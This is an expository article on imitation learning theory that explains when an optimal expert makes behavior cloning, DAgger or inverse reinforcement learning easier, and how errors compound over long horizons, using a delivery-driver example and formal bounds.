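# Expert-optimality assumptions in long-horizon imitation learning

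## Imitation learning and what it means for an expert to be optimal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The recordings show the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each, but not how good each action was. Engineers use the method when it is easier to show the behavior they want than to write a formula for it. For example, "drive well" is a clear instruction to a person but hard to turn into mathematics, as Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. Self-driving cars, autonomous helicopters and robot arms have learned this way. Language models do too, when they train on questions paired with good answers.

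The word "expert" suggests someone who does the task as well as it can be done. Much of the theory does not require this, but some algorithms rely on it.

### A task of H steps

A Markov decision process models a task as a series of decisions. For example, the task might be driving a delivery car across a town to a depot, with an experienced driver as the expert. At each step $h$, the car is in some state $s$ (its position, its speed, the traffic around it) and the driver chooses an action $a$, such as turning or braking. Transition probabilities describe how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and action. A reward function $r_h(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action at step $h$. The episode ends after $H$ decisions, where $H$ is the horizon.

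A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. A deterministic policy always picks a single action in a given state at a given step, and a stochastic policy may randomize. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected total reward over an episode. Two related functions measure the reward still to come from step $h$ onward:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big],\qquad Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\Big].$$

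The value function $V$ is the car's expected return from its current state if $\pi$ does all the driving. The action-value function $Q$ is the expected return if the car takes action $a$ now and $\pi$ drives afterwards. A star marks the best value that any policy could achieve, as in $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $J^*$.

The occupancy measure $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. It gives a second way to write the value, as a sum over all steps, states and actions:

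$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,\,a,\,h} r_h(s,a)\;d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form because it separates the policy's behavior from the reward. The occupancy measure depends only on how the policy moves through the environment, and the reward enters afterwards through a weighted sum. So a learner whose occupancy measure equals the driver's earns the same total reward as the driver under every reward function, including the true one, which the learner never sees.

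The learner usually comes close to the expert's performance but doesn't match it. The imitation gap is $J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)$ under the true reward, where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learner's. The learner has $N$ demonstrations, each a full drive of $H$ states and actions. At a fast rate, the gap shrinks like $1/N$, so ten times the data cuts it to a tenth, whereas at a slow rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ the same improvement takes a hundred times the data.

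The size of the gap means little without the scale of the reward. If each step can give a reward of up to 1 for safe, punctual driving, the total can reach $H$, and the reward is dense. If the reward depends only on whether the parcel arrives, the total is 0 or 1 however long the drive, and the reward is sparse. With $H=1{,}000$, a gap of 0.5 is negligible in the dense case but is half the maximum total in the sparse one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, separate scale from length by letting the total lie anywhere between 0 and a number $R$. Setting $R=H$ gives the dense case, and a constant $R$ gives the sparse one. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a language model solving a math problem as an example of sparse reward, since the solution may be long but the reward depends only on whether it is right.

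### What the learner can draw on

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three settings by the learner's access to the expert and the environment.

In the offline setting, the learner has only the $N$ recordings. If the driver never took a street, the learner has no information about where it leads or what the driver would do there.

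In the known-transition setting, the learner also knows the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states, as it would with an accurate simulator. It still does not know what the driver would do on unvisited streets. But it can now compute the occupancy measure of any policy it considers, and it can plan how to get the car back to the road if it leaves.

In the interactive setting, the learner drives for $N$ episodes without being given a map, and the expert says what the right action is at each state the car reaches. The learner gets at least as much information as in the offline setting, because it can collect ordinary demonstrations by following the expert's advice.

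In practice, the learner can often try actions in the environment but cannot consult the expert further. Theorists often treat this setting as an approximation of the known-transition setting, since the learner can estimate the transitions from enough trial runs.

### Cloning, asking and inferring

Behavior cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The states in the demonstrations are inputs, the expert's actions are labels, and the program searches a class of policies for the one that best predicts the labels. A common criterion is the logarithmic loss, which selects the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. The usual guarantees require realizability, meaning that the class contains the expert's policy. If the expert is a driver and the task is small, with finitely many states, the cloned policy copies the driver in the recorded states, but the data don't determine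 what it does in other states. One mistake can therefore take the car to unfamiliar streets where it makes more, and in the worst case the gap between its performance and the expert's grows with the square of the horizon.

Interactive imitation gets expert labels for those unfamiliar streets. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the program first trains on the expert's own drives. The program then drives, the expert labels the states it reached, and it retrains on all the data so far. This cycle repeats. How much this helps depends on recoverability, a bound $\mu$ on the reward lost by one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. If a wrong turn delays the driver by a minute, $\mu$ is small, but if it makes the driver miss the last ferry,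 $\mu$ can be as large as the whole reward. DAgger also takes up the expert's time, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes variants that need less of it. In ThriftyDAgger the robot requests help only at states that look novel or risky, and in HG-DAgger a human takes over when the policy performs poorly.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains the expert's behavior. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with cloning using the example of a city driver. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning aims to identify what the driver's routes have in common. The algorithm typically alternates between finding a good policy for its current reward estimate and adjusting that estimate to better explain the demonstrations. Adversarial imitation learning, a closely related approach whose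 well-known examples include GAIL and AIRL, trains a policy against a critic that is trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.

An inverse method infers a reward from the expert's actions, so it needs a theory of how those actions depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate call this theory the behavioral model, and the simplest one is that the expert is optimal. Behavior cloning involves no such assumption.

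### When an expert is optimal

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^*$. Following Skalse and Abate, a policy is optimal if it gives positive probability only to optimal actions:

$$\pi_h^E(a\mid s)>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_h^*(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q_h^*(s,a').$$

If this holds at every state, the expert earns the highest possible total reward. The converse fails, as Skalse and Abate note, because a policy can earn the maximum and still choose badly in states it never visits. The reason is visible in an identity that follows from adding up the value lost at each step:

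$$J^*-J(\pi^E)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\big[V_h^*(s_h)-Q_h^*(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when the expert takes the highest-valued actions in the states it reaches. Offline data covers only those states, so it can't show whether the expert is optimal anywhere else. An interactive learner takes the car to places the driver would never have gone and asks for advice there, and even a driver who is flawless on familiar routes may give poor advice in those places.

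An action can be best under an expert's own $Q$ but not under $Q^*$. Suppose a driver avoids a bridge because they would get lost on the other side of the river. Staying on the near side is then best under the driver's own $Q$, but crossing may be best under $Q^*$, because the bridge may be the fastest way to the depot for someone who knows the far side. The driver's choices are optimal if they are best under the driver's own $Q$ at every state, including those across the river. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equations behind this.

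An expert is optimal only relative to a reward. For example, any driver is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. The expert-optimality assumption restricts the expert only because it concerns the true reward, which defines the imitation gap.

A single fork in the road is enough to separate optimality from determinism. The north and south roads are each worth 1, and the center road, which is slower, is worth 0.6. Nothing after the fork matters. Four drivers might face it:

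| Driver | North | South | Center | Expected reward | Deterministic? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Tosses a coin between north and south | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Prefers better roads, with some noise | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.975 | no | no |
| Always takes center | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | yes | no |

The driver who always takes the center road is perfectly predictable but clearly suboptimal, while the coin-tosser is optimal but unpredictable. With finitely many states and actions, some deterministic optimal policy always exists, but an optimal expert need not follow it, because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where a math question can have millions of correct written solutions, and an optimal demonstrator may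 spread its answers over them in any way.

Many theorems in the field assume a deterministic expert. This assumption concerns how quickly a learner can infer the expert's behavior from data, not how good the expert is. One recording of a deterministic driver at a fork shows which way that driver always goes there, but it takes many recordings to estimate how often a driver who chooses at random takes each road.

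The noisy driver in the table is soft-optimal, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, here with $\beta=5$. Skalse and Abate call this Boltzmann rationality. Maximum-entropy methods use a similar model, in which the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the two models coincide at a single fork. Such models are popular because people make mistakes and act on limited information, so strict optimality is unrealistic. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so it is strictly optimal only where all the actions tie. Elsewhere, it approaches optimality as $\beta$ grows but never reaches it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore excludes deterministic experts from its framework, treating them as a limiting case.

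An expert is near-optimal if its value is within a stated margin of $J^*$. With a margin of 0.03, the noisy driver is near-optimal at a single fork. But if the driver faces the same fork at each of 1,000 steps, regardless of which road it took before, the loss adds up to about 25 out of 1,000. A soft-optimal expert with a fixed $\beta$ can therefore fall outside any fixed margin if the task is long enough.

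The remaining case is the merely competent expert, like the driver on the center road, who completes the task with no guarantee of how close to optimal they are. Real demonstrators vary a good deal. In the DAgger experiments, Ross and colleagues collected car-racing data from a human and Super Mario Bros. data from a near-optimal planner.

### Matching the expert, and using its optimality

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that most imitation learning aims only to match the expert, though it also reports growing concern about suboptimal experts. An expert need not be optimal for a learner to match it. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, and Joshi and colleagues require only that the learner's value come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. A program that copies the center-road driver exactly has an imitation gap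 of zero but earns 0.4 less than it could. If it takes the north road by mistake, its gap is −0.4. When the expert is optimal, the gap cannot be negative, and matching the expert is the same as solving the task.

An optimal expert is obviously better to copy than a suboptimal one. It might also be easier to copy, in two quite different ways, but this is much less obvious.

One possibility is that the demonstrations happen to be optimal. Behavior cloning with a given class of policies fits the same policy to the same recordings whatever the true reward is, so it cannot exploit the driver's optimality. Its performance gap to the driver might still be smaller. For example, if the cloned policy confuses the north road with the south road, the mistake does not reduce its reward.

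The other is that the algorithm uses the assumption that the expert is optimal. If the driver goes north, it infers that no other road at that fork is worth more, and it discards every reward function under which one is. With a map, it can then plan for the reward functions that remain. This inference is reliable only if the expert is optimal. With the center-road driver, the algorithm discards the true reward function, an error cloning cannot make because it infers nothing about rewards.

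Joshi and colleagues build the distinction into their definitions, with one learning problem for arbitrary demonstrators and another in which the learner is promised that the demonstrator is optimal. For a given algorithm, the benefit of optimal data is any drop in its largest imitation gap when the combinations of environment, reward and expert are restricted to those in which the expert is optimal. The benefit of knowing that the expert is optimal is any further drop, over those same combinations, that a different algorithm designed for optimal experts can achieve.

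Papers sometimes assume expert optimality under another name. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an inverse problem as well-specified, or realizable, if some reward in the learner's class has a soft-optimal policy that reproduces the expert's behavior. This condition restricts both the expert and the reward class. Joshi and colleagues also make a realizability assumption, that the reward class contains the true reward, but theirs places no restriction on how well the demonstrator acts.

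In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues examined whether optimal data, or knowing that the expert is optimal, reduces the imitation gap when a learner has $N$ demonstrations and the horizon $H$ keeps growing. They showed that assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case when the transitions are unknown, even if the learner can query the expert, but provably can when the transitions are known. Their results concern deterministic experts in tasks with finitely many states, where the expert may follow a different rule at every step. Because these are worst-case results, optimal data may still help on easier problems.

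## How errors compound over a long horizon

A cloned policy that chooses wrongly once in a thousand decisions can still collect much less reward than its expert, depending on what happens after the wrong choice. What happens after a wrong choice also determines whether an optimal expert is any easier to imitate when the learner doesn't know where its actions lead.

### From one mistake to a quadratic loss

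Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions influence which states it reaches next. They showed that errors compound as a result, and their bound on the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

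Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) give a short, informal version of the argument. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the expert is deterministic. Until its first mistake, the learner picks a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step. In the worst case, it can't recover from that mistake and gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

The first mistake falls on step $t$ if the learner gets $t-1$ steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. The learner then forfeits the reward of step $t$ and of every later step, at most $H-t+1$ in total. Adding up over all the possible times of the first mistake gives

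$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;e\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\;=\;\frac{eH(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;eH^2.$$

With $H=100$ and $e=0.001$, the first sum comes to 4.9 out of a possible 100, and the simpler bound $eH^2$ is 10. If each mistake cost only the reward of the step on which it happened, the loss would be 0.1. The difference widens with the horizon:

| Horizon | Loss if each mistake costs one step | Loss if the first mistake costs the rest of the episode | $eH^2$ |
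|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 nearly quadruples the loss. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, but only because most episodes already contain a mistake and the learner can't lose more than the whole reward.

*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) proves a bound on the learner's expected loss that does not require its mistakes to be independent. Suppose that at each step the learner's policy differs from the expert's in at most a fraction $e$ of the states the expert visits. Over $H$ steps, the chance that an expert episode contains any such state is at most $eH$. In all other episodes, the two policies behave identically and receive the same reward. An episode with a disagreement loses at most $H$ in reward, so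 the expected loss is at most $eH^2$.

Of the two factors of $H$ in the bound, one is the number of opportunities to make a mistake, and the other is the reward at stake when a mistake happens. If the reward is sparse and totals at most 1, the second factor disappears and the bound is $eH$. The proof treats an action as correct only if it matches the expert's exactly, which suits discrete actions, such as choosing between a few roads, better than continuous ones, such as setting a steering angle. With continuous actions, small deviations can grow exponentially with the horizon.

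The derivation assumes nothing about how good the expert is, so it holds for the driver who always takes the slow center road as well as for an optimal driver.

### What the quadratic bound leaves open

The bound converts an error rate into a loss, but it takes the error rate as given. Ross and Bagnell give an example in which a learner that departs from the expert with probability $e$ loses an amount of order $eH^2$, so the conversion cannot be improved in general. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning solves the same example from a single demonstration, with an imitation gap of exactly zero, so the example does not prove that compounding is unavoidable.

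For example, suppose the delivery car starts from the same place every day, the traffic never varies, and the driver is deterministic. Every drive then passes through the same 100 states. A learner that errs with probability 0.001 at each state may lose 4.9, but a sensible program would not make these errors, because one recording contains the right action for every state the car will meet. A program that copies the recording has $e=0$.

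What matters is therefore how small a learner can make $e$ with $N$ demonstrations. For behavior cloning in a task with $|S|$ states and a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues answer this with a short calculation. The cloned policy is right in every state that appears in the recordings at the step in question, so it can err only in states that all $N$ recordings missed. If the expert is in some state at step $t$ with probability $p$, the recordings miss that state with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore contributes $p(1-p)^N$ to the error rate on average. This product is small when $p$ is large, because the recordings almost certainly include the state, and also when $p$ is tiny, because the car hardly ever goes there. It peaks at $p=1/(N+1)$ and never exceeds $4/(9N)$. Summing over the states gives an average error rate of at most $4|S|/(9N)$, and multiplying by $H^2$ gives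 an imitation gap of at most

$$\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

The gap shrinks at the fast rate of $1/N$ but grows with the square of the horizon. A better algorithm might improve on this.

### A task that is hard for every learner

To rule this out, Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a family of tasks on which every algorithm does badly. In driving terms, the car comes to a junction at each step, and one of the $|S|$ states, $b$, is a ditch the car can never leave. Another state is a common junction, and the remaining $|S|-2$ are rare junctions, each coming up with probability $1/(N+1)$. They chose this probability because, by the calculation above, a state does the most damage when it comes up this often.

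Exactly one action is right at each junction, and the expert takes it. The right action pays 1, and the environment then draws the next junction afresh from the same distribution $\rho$. Any other action pays nothing and puts the car in the ditch, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode:

$$P_t(\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\rho & s\neq b,\ a=\pi_t^E(s)\\ \text{ditch } b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r_t(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & s\neq b,\ a=\pi_t^E(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

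In the proof, the right action is drawn at random, independently for every junction and every step, so the expert's action at one junction carries no information about the right action at any other junction, or at the same junction one step later.

One example has 12 states, two actions, 100 steps and 999 demonstrations. Ten of the states are rare junctions, each with probability 0.001. For any given step, all the recordings miss a given rare junction with probability $0.999^{999}$, or about 0.37. The car is therefore at an unrecorded junction on about 0.37% of its steps. It can only guess there, and it guesses wrong half the time, so $e$ is about 0.0018. The expected loss is about 8.8 out of 100, or about 33 out of 200 if the horizon doubles. No algorithm can do better on average over the random choice of right actions, because the demonstrations contain no information about the right action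 at an unrecorded junction.

For the general rate, the proof splits the episode in half. The chance that the car reaches an unrecorded junction during the first half is of order $|S|H/N$, as long as this is below 1. A wrong guess there costs at least the whole second half, $H/2$. The product is of order $|S|H^2/N$. This is an average over the random right actions, so at least one particular assignment of them must be as bad as the average. Hence for every learner there is some task, with a deterministic expert, on which the expected gap is at least of order

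$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}.$$

Behavior cloning already achieves this order, so in the worst case no offline algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor.

The frequency of the rare junctions depends on $N$, so the theorem's lower bound applies only to the hardest town for each dataset size. In a fixed town, enough recordings eventually cover every junction at every step, and the gap from cloning then falls much faster than $1/N$.

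### Why an optimal expert does not help here

The theorem is stated for deterministic experts, without reference to optimality, but the reward in its proof makes the expert optimal at every state, including those it never visits. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and the expert earns 1 at every step, for a total of $H$. In the ditch every action has value 0, so any action the expert might take there is also optimal.

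The hard tasks therefore remain even if we consider only optimal experts, and the worst-case gap still has the same order. Each of these junctions has only one good action and every other action is disastrous, unlike the fork, where both roads are equally good.

An algorithm designed for optimal experts does no better. Suppose its designer knows everything about the construction, including the ditch, the form of the reward, and that the expert is optimal, except which actions are right. At an unrecorded junction, the algorithm can infer that the expert would take the action that avoids the ditch, but it can't determine which action that is. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, given the recordings, every deterministic policy that agrees with them is equally likely to be the expert's. Each of these policies is optimal in its own version of the task, so assuming that the expert is optimal rules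 out none of them.

Syed and Schapire concluded that near-optimal experts are easier to imitate and need fewer demonstrations, but their bound for such experts improves the dependence on the error rate and worsens the dependence on the horizon $H$. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability at most $e$, the bound is $2\sqrt{e}H^2$ for an arbitrary expert and $4eH^3+\Delta$ for an expert whose value is $\Delta$ below the best possible. At $H=100$, the second bound can be smaller only if $e$ is below 0.000025.

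The improvement also comes from experts who randomize. Syed and Schapire give the example of an optimal expert who, like the coin-tosser at the fork, picks one of two actions at random in every state. A deterministic learner disagrees with this expert half the time, however much data it has, but loses nothing. For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most $eH^2$ even without assuming optimality, and the experts in the hard tasks are deterministic.

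In their 2021 paper on known transitions, Rajaraman and colleagues explain that a learner can beat the quadratic rate only if it recovers quickly from earlier mistakes, which requires knowing where its actions lead. In the hard task, a learner that knew the transitions could immediately identify the right action in each state, because it is the only one that doesn't lead to a bad state. With known transitions, the worst-case gap between the learner and the expert grows more slowly, like $H^{3/2}$.

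### Asking the expert

A learner that can consult the expert seems to have another way to avoid compounding errors, because it can learn what to do after a mistake. Before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that train over several episodes and gradually shift control from the expert to the learned policy.

In the hard task, asking the expert gives the learner no advantage over ordinary demonstrations. If the learner ignores the expert's advice at some junction, it lands in the ditch, where no action matters and so further advice is useless. It learns most by following the advice at every step, which yields $N$ ordinary demonstrations after $N$ episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore conclude that the lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$ applies to DAgger and every other interactive method. The expert is the same one as before, so the bound also applies when the expert is optimal.

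Most real mistakes are less final than this. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road can usually steer back. Recoverability bounds the cost of one such mistake by $\mu$. Formally, for every state, step and action,

$$Q_h^{\pi^E}\big(s,\pi_h^E(s)\big)-Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a)\;\le\;\mu.$$

In the hard task the left side is as large as $H$, since a wrong action at the first step costs the entire reward.

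A small $\mu$ changes how mistakes add up. The imitation gap equals the sum, over the steps of the learner's own drive, of what each of its actions would cost if the expert took over next. An action that matches the expert's costs nothing, and any other costs at most $\mu$:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi}\Big[Q_h^{\pi^E}\big(s_h,\pi_h^E(s_h)\big)-Q_h^{\pi^E}(s_h,a_h)\Big]\;\le\;\mu He.$$

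Here $e$ is the learner's average error rate in the states it visits itself, so an interactive method needs the expert's advice in those states. Recoverability replaces one factor of $H$ in the $eH^2$ bound with $\mu$. With $H=100$, $e=0.001$ and $\mu=2$, the bound is 0.2, and with $\mu=H$ it is $eH^2$ again.

Like the earlier bound, this one does not show how small $e$ can be. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues bounded $e$ in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021). Their learner drives one episode at a time and updates its policy from the expert's advice after each. This produces $N$ policies, and the learner picks one at random for each new drive. They prove that its error rate is of order $|S|/N$, so the imitation gap is at most of order $\mu|S|H/N$.

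They also show that no interactive learner can improve on this order once $N$ is at least $|S|H$. Their proof multiplies every reward in the hard task by $\mu/H$, so that no wrong action loses more than $\mu$ in reward. This rescaling doesn't change which actions are best, so the expert is still optimal. Assuming that the expert is optimal therefore cannot improve the interactive rate either.

An offline learner gets no such benefit from recoverability. To show this, Rajaraman and colleagues add a single action that gets the car out of the ditch. An expert in the ditch would use it at once, so the task is recoverable with $\mu=1$. But the expert never ends up there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get out. If there are at least $H$ actions to choose from, the offline learner has a constant probability of failing to find the right one, and the worst-case gap is again of order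 $|S|H^2/N$. The construction requires a large number of actions, because with only two, random guessing would free the car in about two steps. Even so, the result gives a reason DAgger often outperforms cloning in practice, which the original lower bound could not explain.

Recoverability and optimality don't imply each other, though both suggest a capable expert. The expert in the hard task is optimal, yet a single wrong action can lose the whole reward. The driver who always takes the center road at the fork is far from optimal, but $\mu$ is zero because either of the other roads would be better.

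### A separate rule for every step

The lower bound also relies on the expert following a different rule at each step. In the hard task, seeing the right action at a junction on step 3 doesn't help the learner at the same junction on step 70. If the expert followed one rule throughout, each demonstration would provide $H$ examples of that rule instead of one, and the learner's error rate could fall by a factor of about $H$.

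Rajaraman and colleagues analyze experts that use a linear scoring rule. Each state-action pair has $d$ known features, and the expert takes the action with the highest weighted sum of features. If the weights may differ from step to step, their bound for behavior cloning is of order $dH^2/N$, up to logarithmic factors. If the weights are the same at every step, an algorithm that learns to predict the expert's whole action sequence at once reduces the bound to $dH/N$, because it makes errors in only a fraction of about $d/N$ of episodes, and each of those episodes loses at most $H$ in reward. Later work on log-loss behavior cloning obtained linear dependence on the horizon for much more general policies.

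An optimal expert may act differently in the same situation at different times, because the best action often depends on how much of the episode is left. For example, a detour to refuel may be worthwhile at the start of a delivery round but pointless just before the end. A mediocre driver, by contrast, may do the same thing at a junction all day.

Optimality can make the expert's policy easier to represent. Rajaraman and colleagues note that if $Q^*$ is a weighted sum of the features, an optimal expert chooses actions by a linear score. But the weights may still change from step to step, and this setting includes the small tasks with finitely many states as a special case, so the worst-case error is still quadratic in the horizon. With unknown transitions and a separate rule for each step, assuming an optimal expert therefore improves the worst case by at most a constant factor.

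## Why optimal demonstrations can speed up behavior cloning

The experts in the hard junction task never randomize, and they follow a separate rule at every step. Many real experts do randomize and share one rule across steps. A driver who treats a junction the same way all day is much easier to copy, whether or not they drive well. If the driver also randomizes, behavior cloning can need a hundredth as many demonstrations from an optimal driver as from a bad one. Foster and colleagues proved the result about shared rules, and the result about optimal experts follows from a formula in the same paper.

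### Fitting whole drives

Behavior cloning with the log loss picks, from a class of policies $\Pi$, the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}.$$

This looks like a criterion for single steps, but it also fits whole drives. Under a policy $\pi$, a complete drive has probability

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)=P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

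The transition probabilities are the same for every policy. The policy that makes the recorded actions most probable therefore also makes the recorded drives most probable, and the learner can find it without knowing the transitions. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and they have a standard bound on its error. The bound uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions,

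$$D^2(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q})=\sum_{x}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}(x)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{Q}(x)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they never overlap. If $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the distance between the learner's drives and the expert's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$.

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that the imitation gap is at most $4R$ times this distance, where $R$ is the range of the total reward. Hence

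$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon $H$ can affect this formula only through $R$, which equals $H$ if the reward is dense, or through the size of the policy class.

### Counting bad drives instead of bad steps

The proof compares the expert's and learner's policies over a whole episode. Suppose the expert chooses every action, and in each state we also record the action the learner would take. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the two disagree at least once during the episode. As in Syed and Schapire's argument, only episodes with a disagreement can contribute to the imitation gap, each by at most $R$, so the gap is at most $R\rho$.

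Now they swap seats. The probability of a drive without disagreement is

$$1-\rho=\sum_{s_{1:H},\,a_{1:H}}P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h^E(a_h\mid s_h)\,\hat\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

and exchanging $\pi^E$ and $\hat\pi$ leaves this product unchanged. Until the first disagreement both would take the car to the same places, so it makes no difference who is at the wheel. The older analysis had to account for the unfamiliar states that a learner reaches after a mistake. Here those states drop out, because the proof has already written off the whole drive. The remaining step is to show that for a deterministic expert $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, which gives the bound.

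The older argument limits the fraction of bad drives to $He$, which is $H$ times the error rate per step. The fraction reaches this limit only if every error falls in a different drive. A learner that uses the same rule throughout a drive tends to repeat its errors within that drive. Suppose it errs on 0.1% of steps, and all of these errors fall in the same 0.1% of its 100-step drives. The older bound allows a loss of 10 out of 100, while counting bad drives gives a bound of 0.1.

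Foster and colleagues add that a learner that minimizes its number of wrong actions gets the same rate, provided that the class contains only deterministic policies and the learner fits the recordings perfectly. The two objectives then agree because zero wrong actions means zero bad drives. This equivalence fails if the optimizer leaves a few errors. Log loss can also fit experts who randomize, which is another advantage.

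### One rule or a hundred

The term $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much the learner has to find out. A town with 12 states and two actions has $2^{12}$ deterministic rules, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 8.3 if the driver uses one rule throughout. If the driver may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{1200}$ possibilities and $\log|\Pi|$ is about 832. With 10,000 demonstrations, dense reward and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap is 0.96 out of 100 for the single rule and 67 for the separate rules.

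This removes the apparent conflict with the quadratic lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$. The experts in that proof use a separate rule at each step, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows linearly with $H$, and the log-loss bound is also quadratic when $R=H$. If all steps share one rule, the log-loss bound is linear in $H$ for dense reward and independent of $H$ for sparse reward.

A shared rule can still depend on the time. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can act differently at every step while using the same parameters. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all experimental work on imitation shares parameters in this way, so their bound describes practice better than the quadratic one, at least where its other assumptions hold. Both bounds apply to bad experts as well as good ones.

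### Experts who randomize

The passenger-seat argument fails for a driver who chooses between actions by tossing a coin. Two drivers who follow this same policy with separate coins disagree half the time, so $\rho$ is large even when the learner has copied the expert perfectly.

Randomness also makes some errors harder to detect. If the driver never takes the center road and the clone takes it with a small probability $p$, the squared Hellinger distance between them is about $p$. But if the driver takes the north road half the time and the clone takes it with probability $0.5+p$, the squared distance is only about $p^2$. Since $N$ demonstrations reduce the squared distance to order $1/N$, they limit the clone's probability of taking a road the driver never takes to order $1/N$, but limit its errors in the frequencies of the other roads only to order $1/\sqrt N$.

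An error in the frequencies does not always reduce the clone's return. Say a driver tosses a coin each morning to choose between a north and a south road, stays on the chosen road for 100 steps, and happens to take north on 55 of 100 recorded days. Whichever roads give a reward, the recordings are the same and the clone takes north 55% of the time. If both roads give a reward of 1 per step, the clone's expected return equals the driver's. If only the south road does, the clone's expected return is 5 lower, and if only the north road does, it is 5 higher.

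Foster and colleagues capture the difference with a variance,

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\Big[\big(V_h^{\pi^E}(s_h)-Q_h^{\pi^E}(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big].$$

It measures how much the driver's own random choices change the return the driver can expect. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constant factors, log-loss cloning has an imitation gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;\frac{R\,\log N\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

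The square-root term shrinks slowly, while the rest shrinks at the fast rate up to a logarithmic factor. The variance is at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most $R^2$. Under dense reward, the square-root term can therefore be as large as $H\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows with the square of the horizon, even if the driver uses a single rule.

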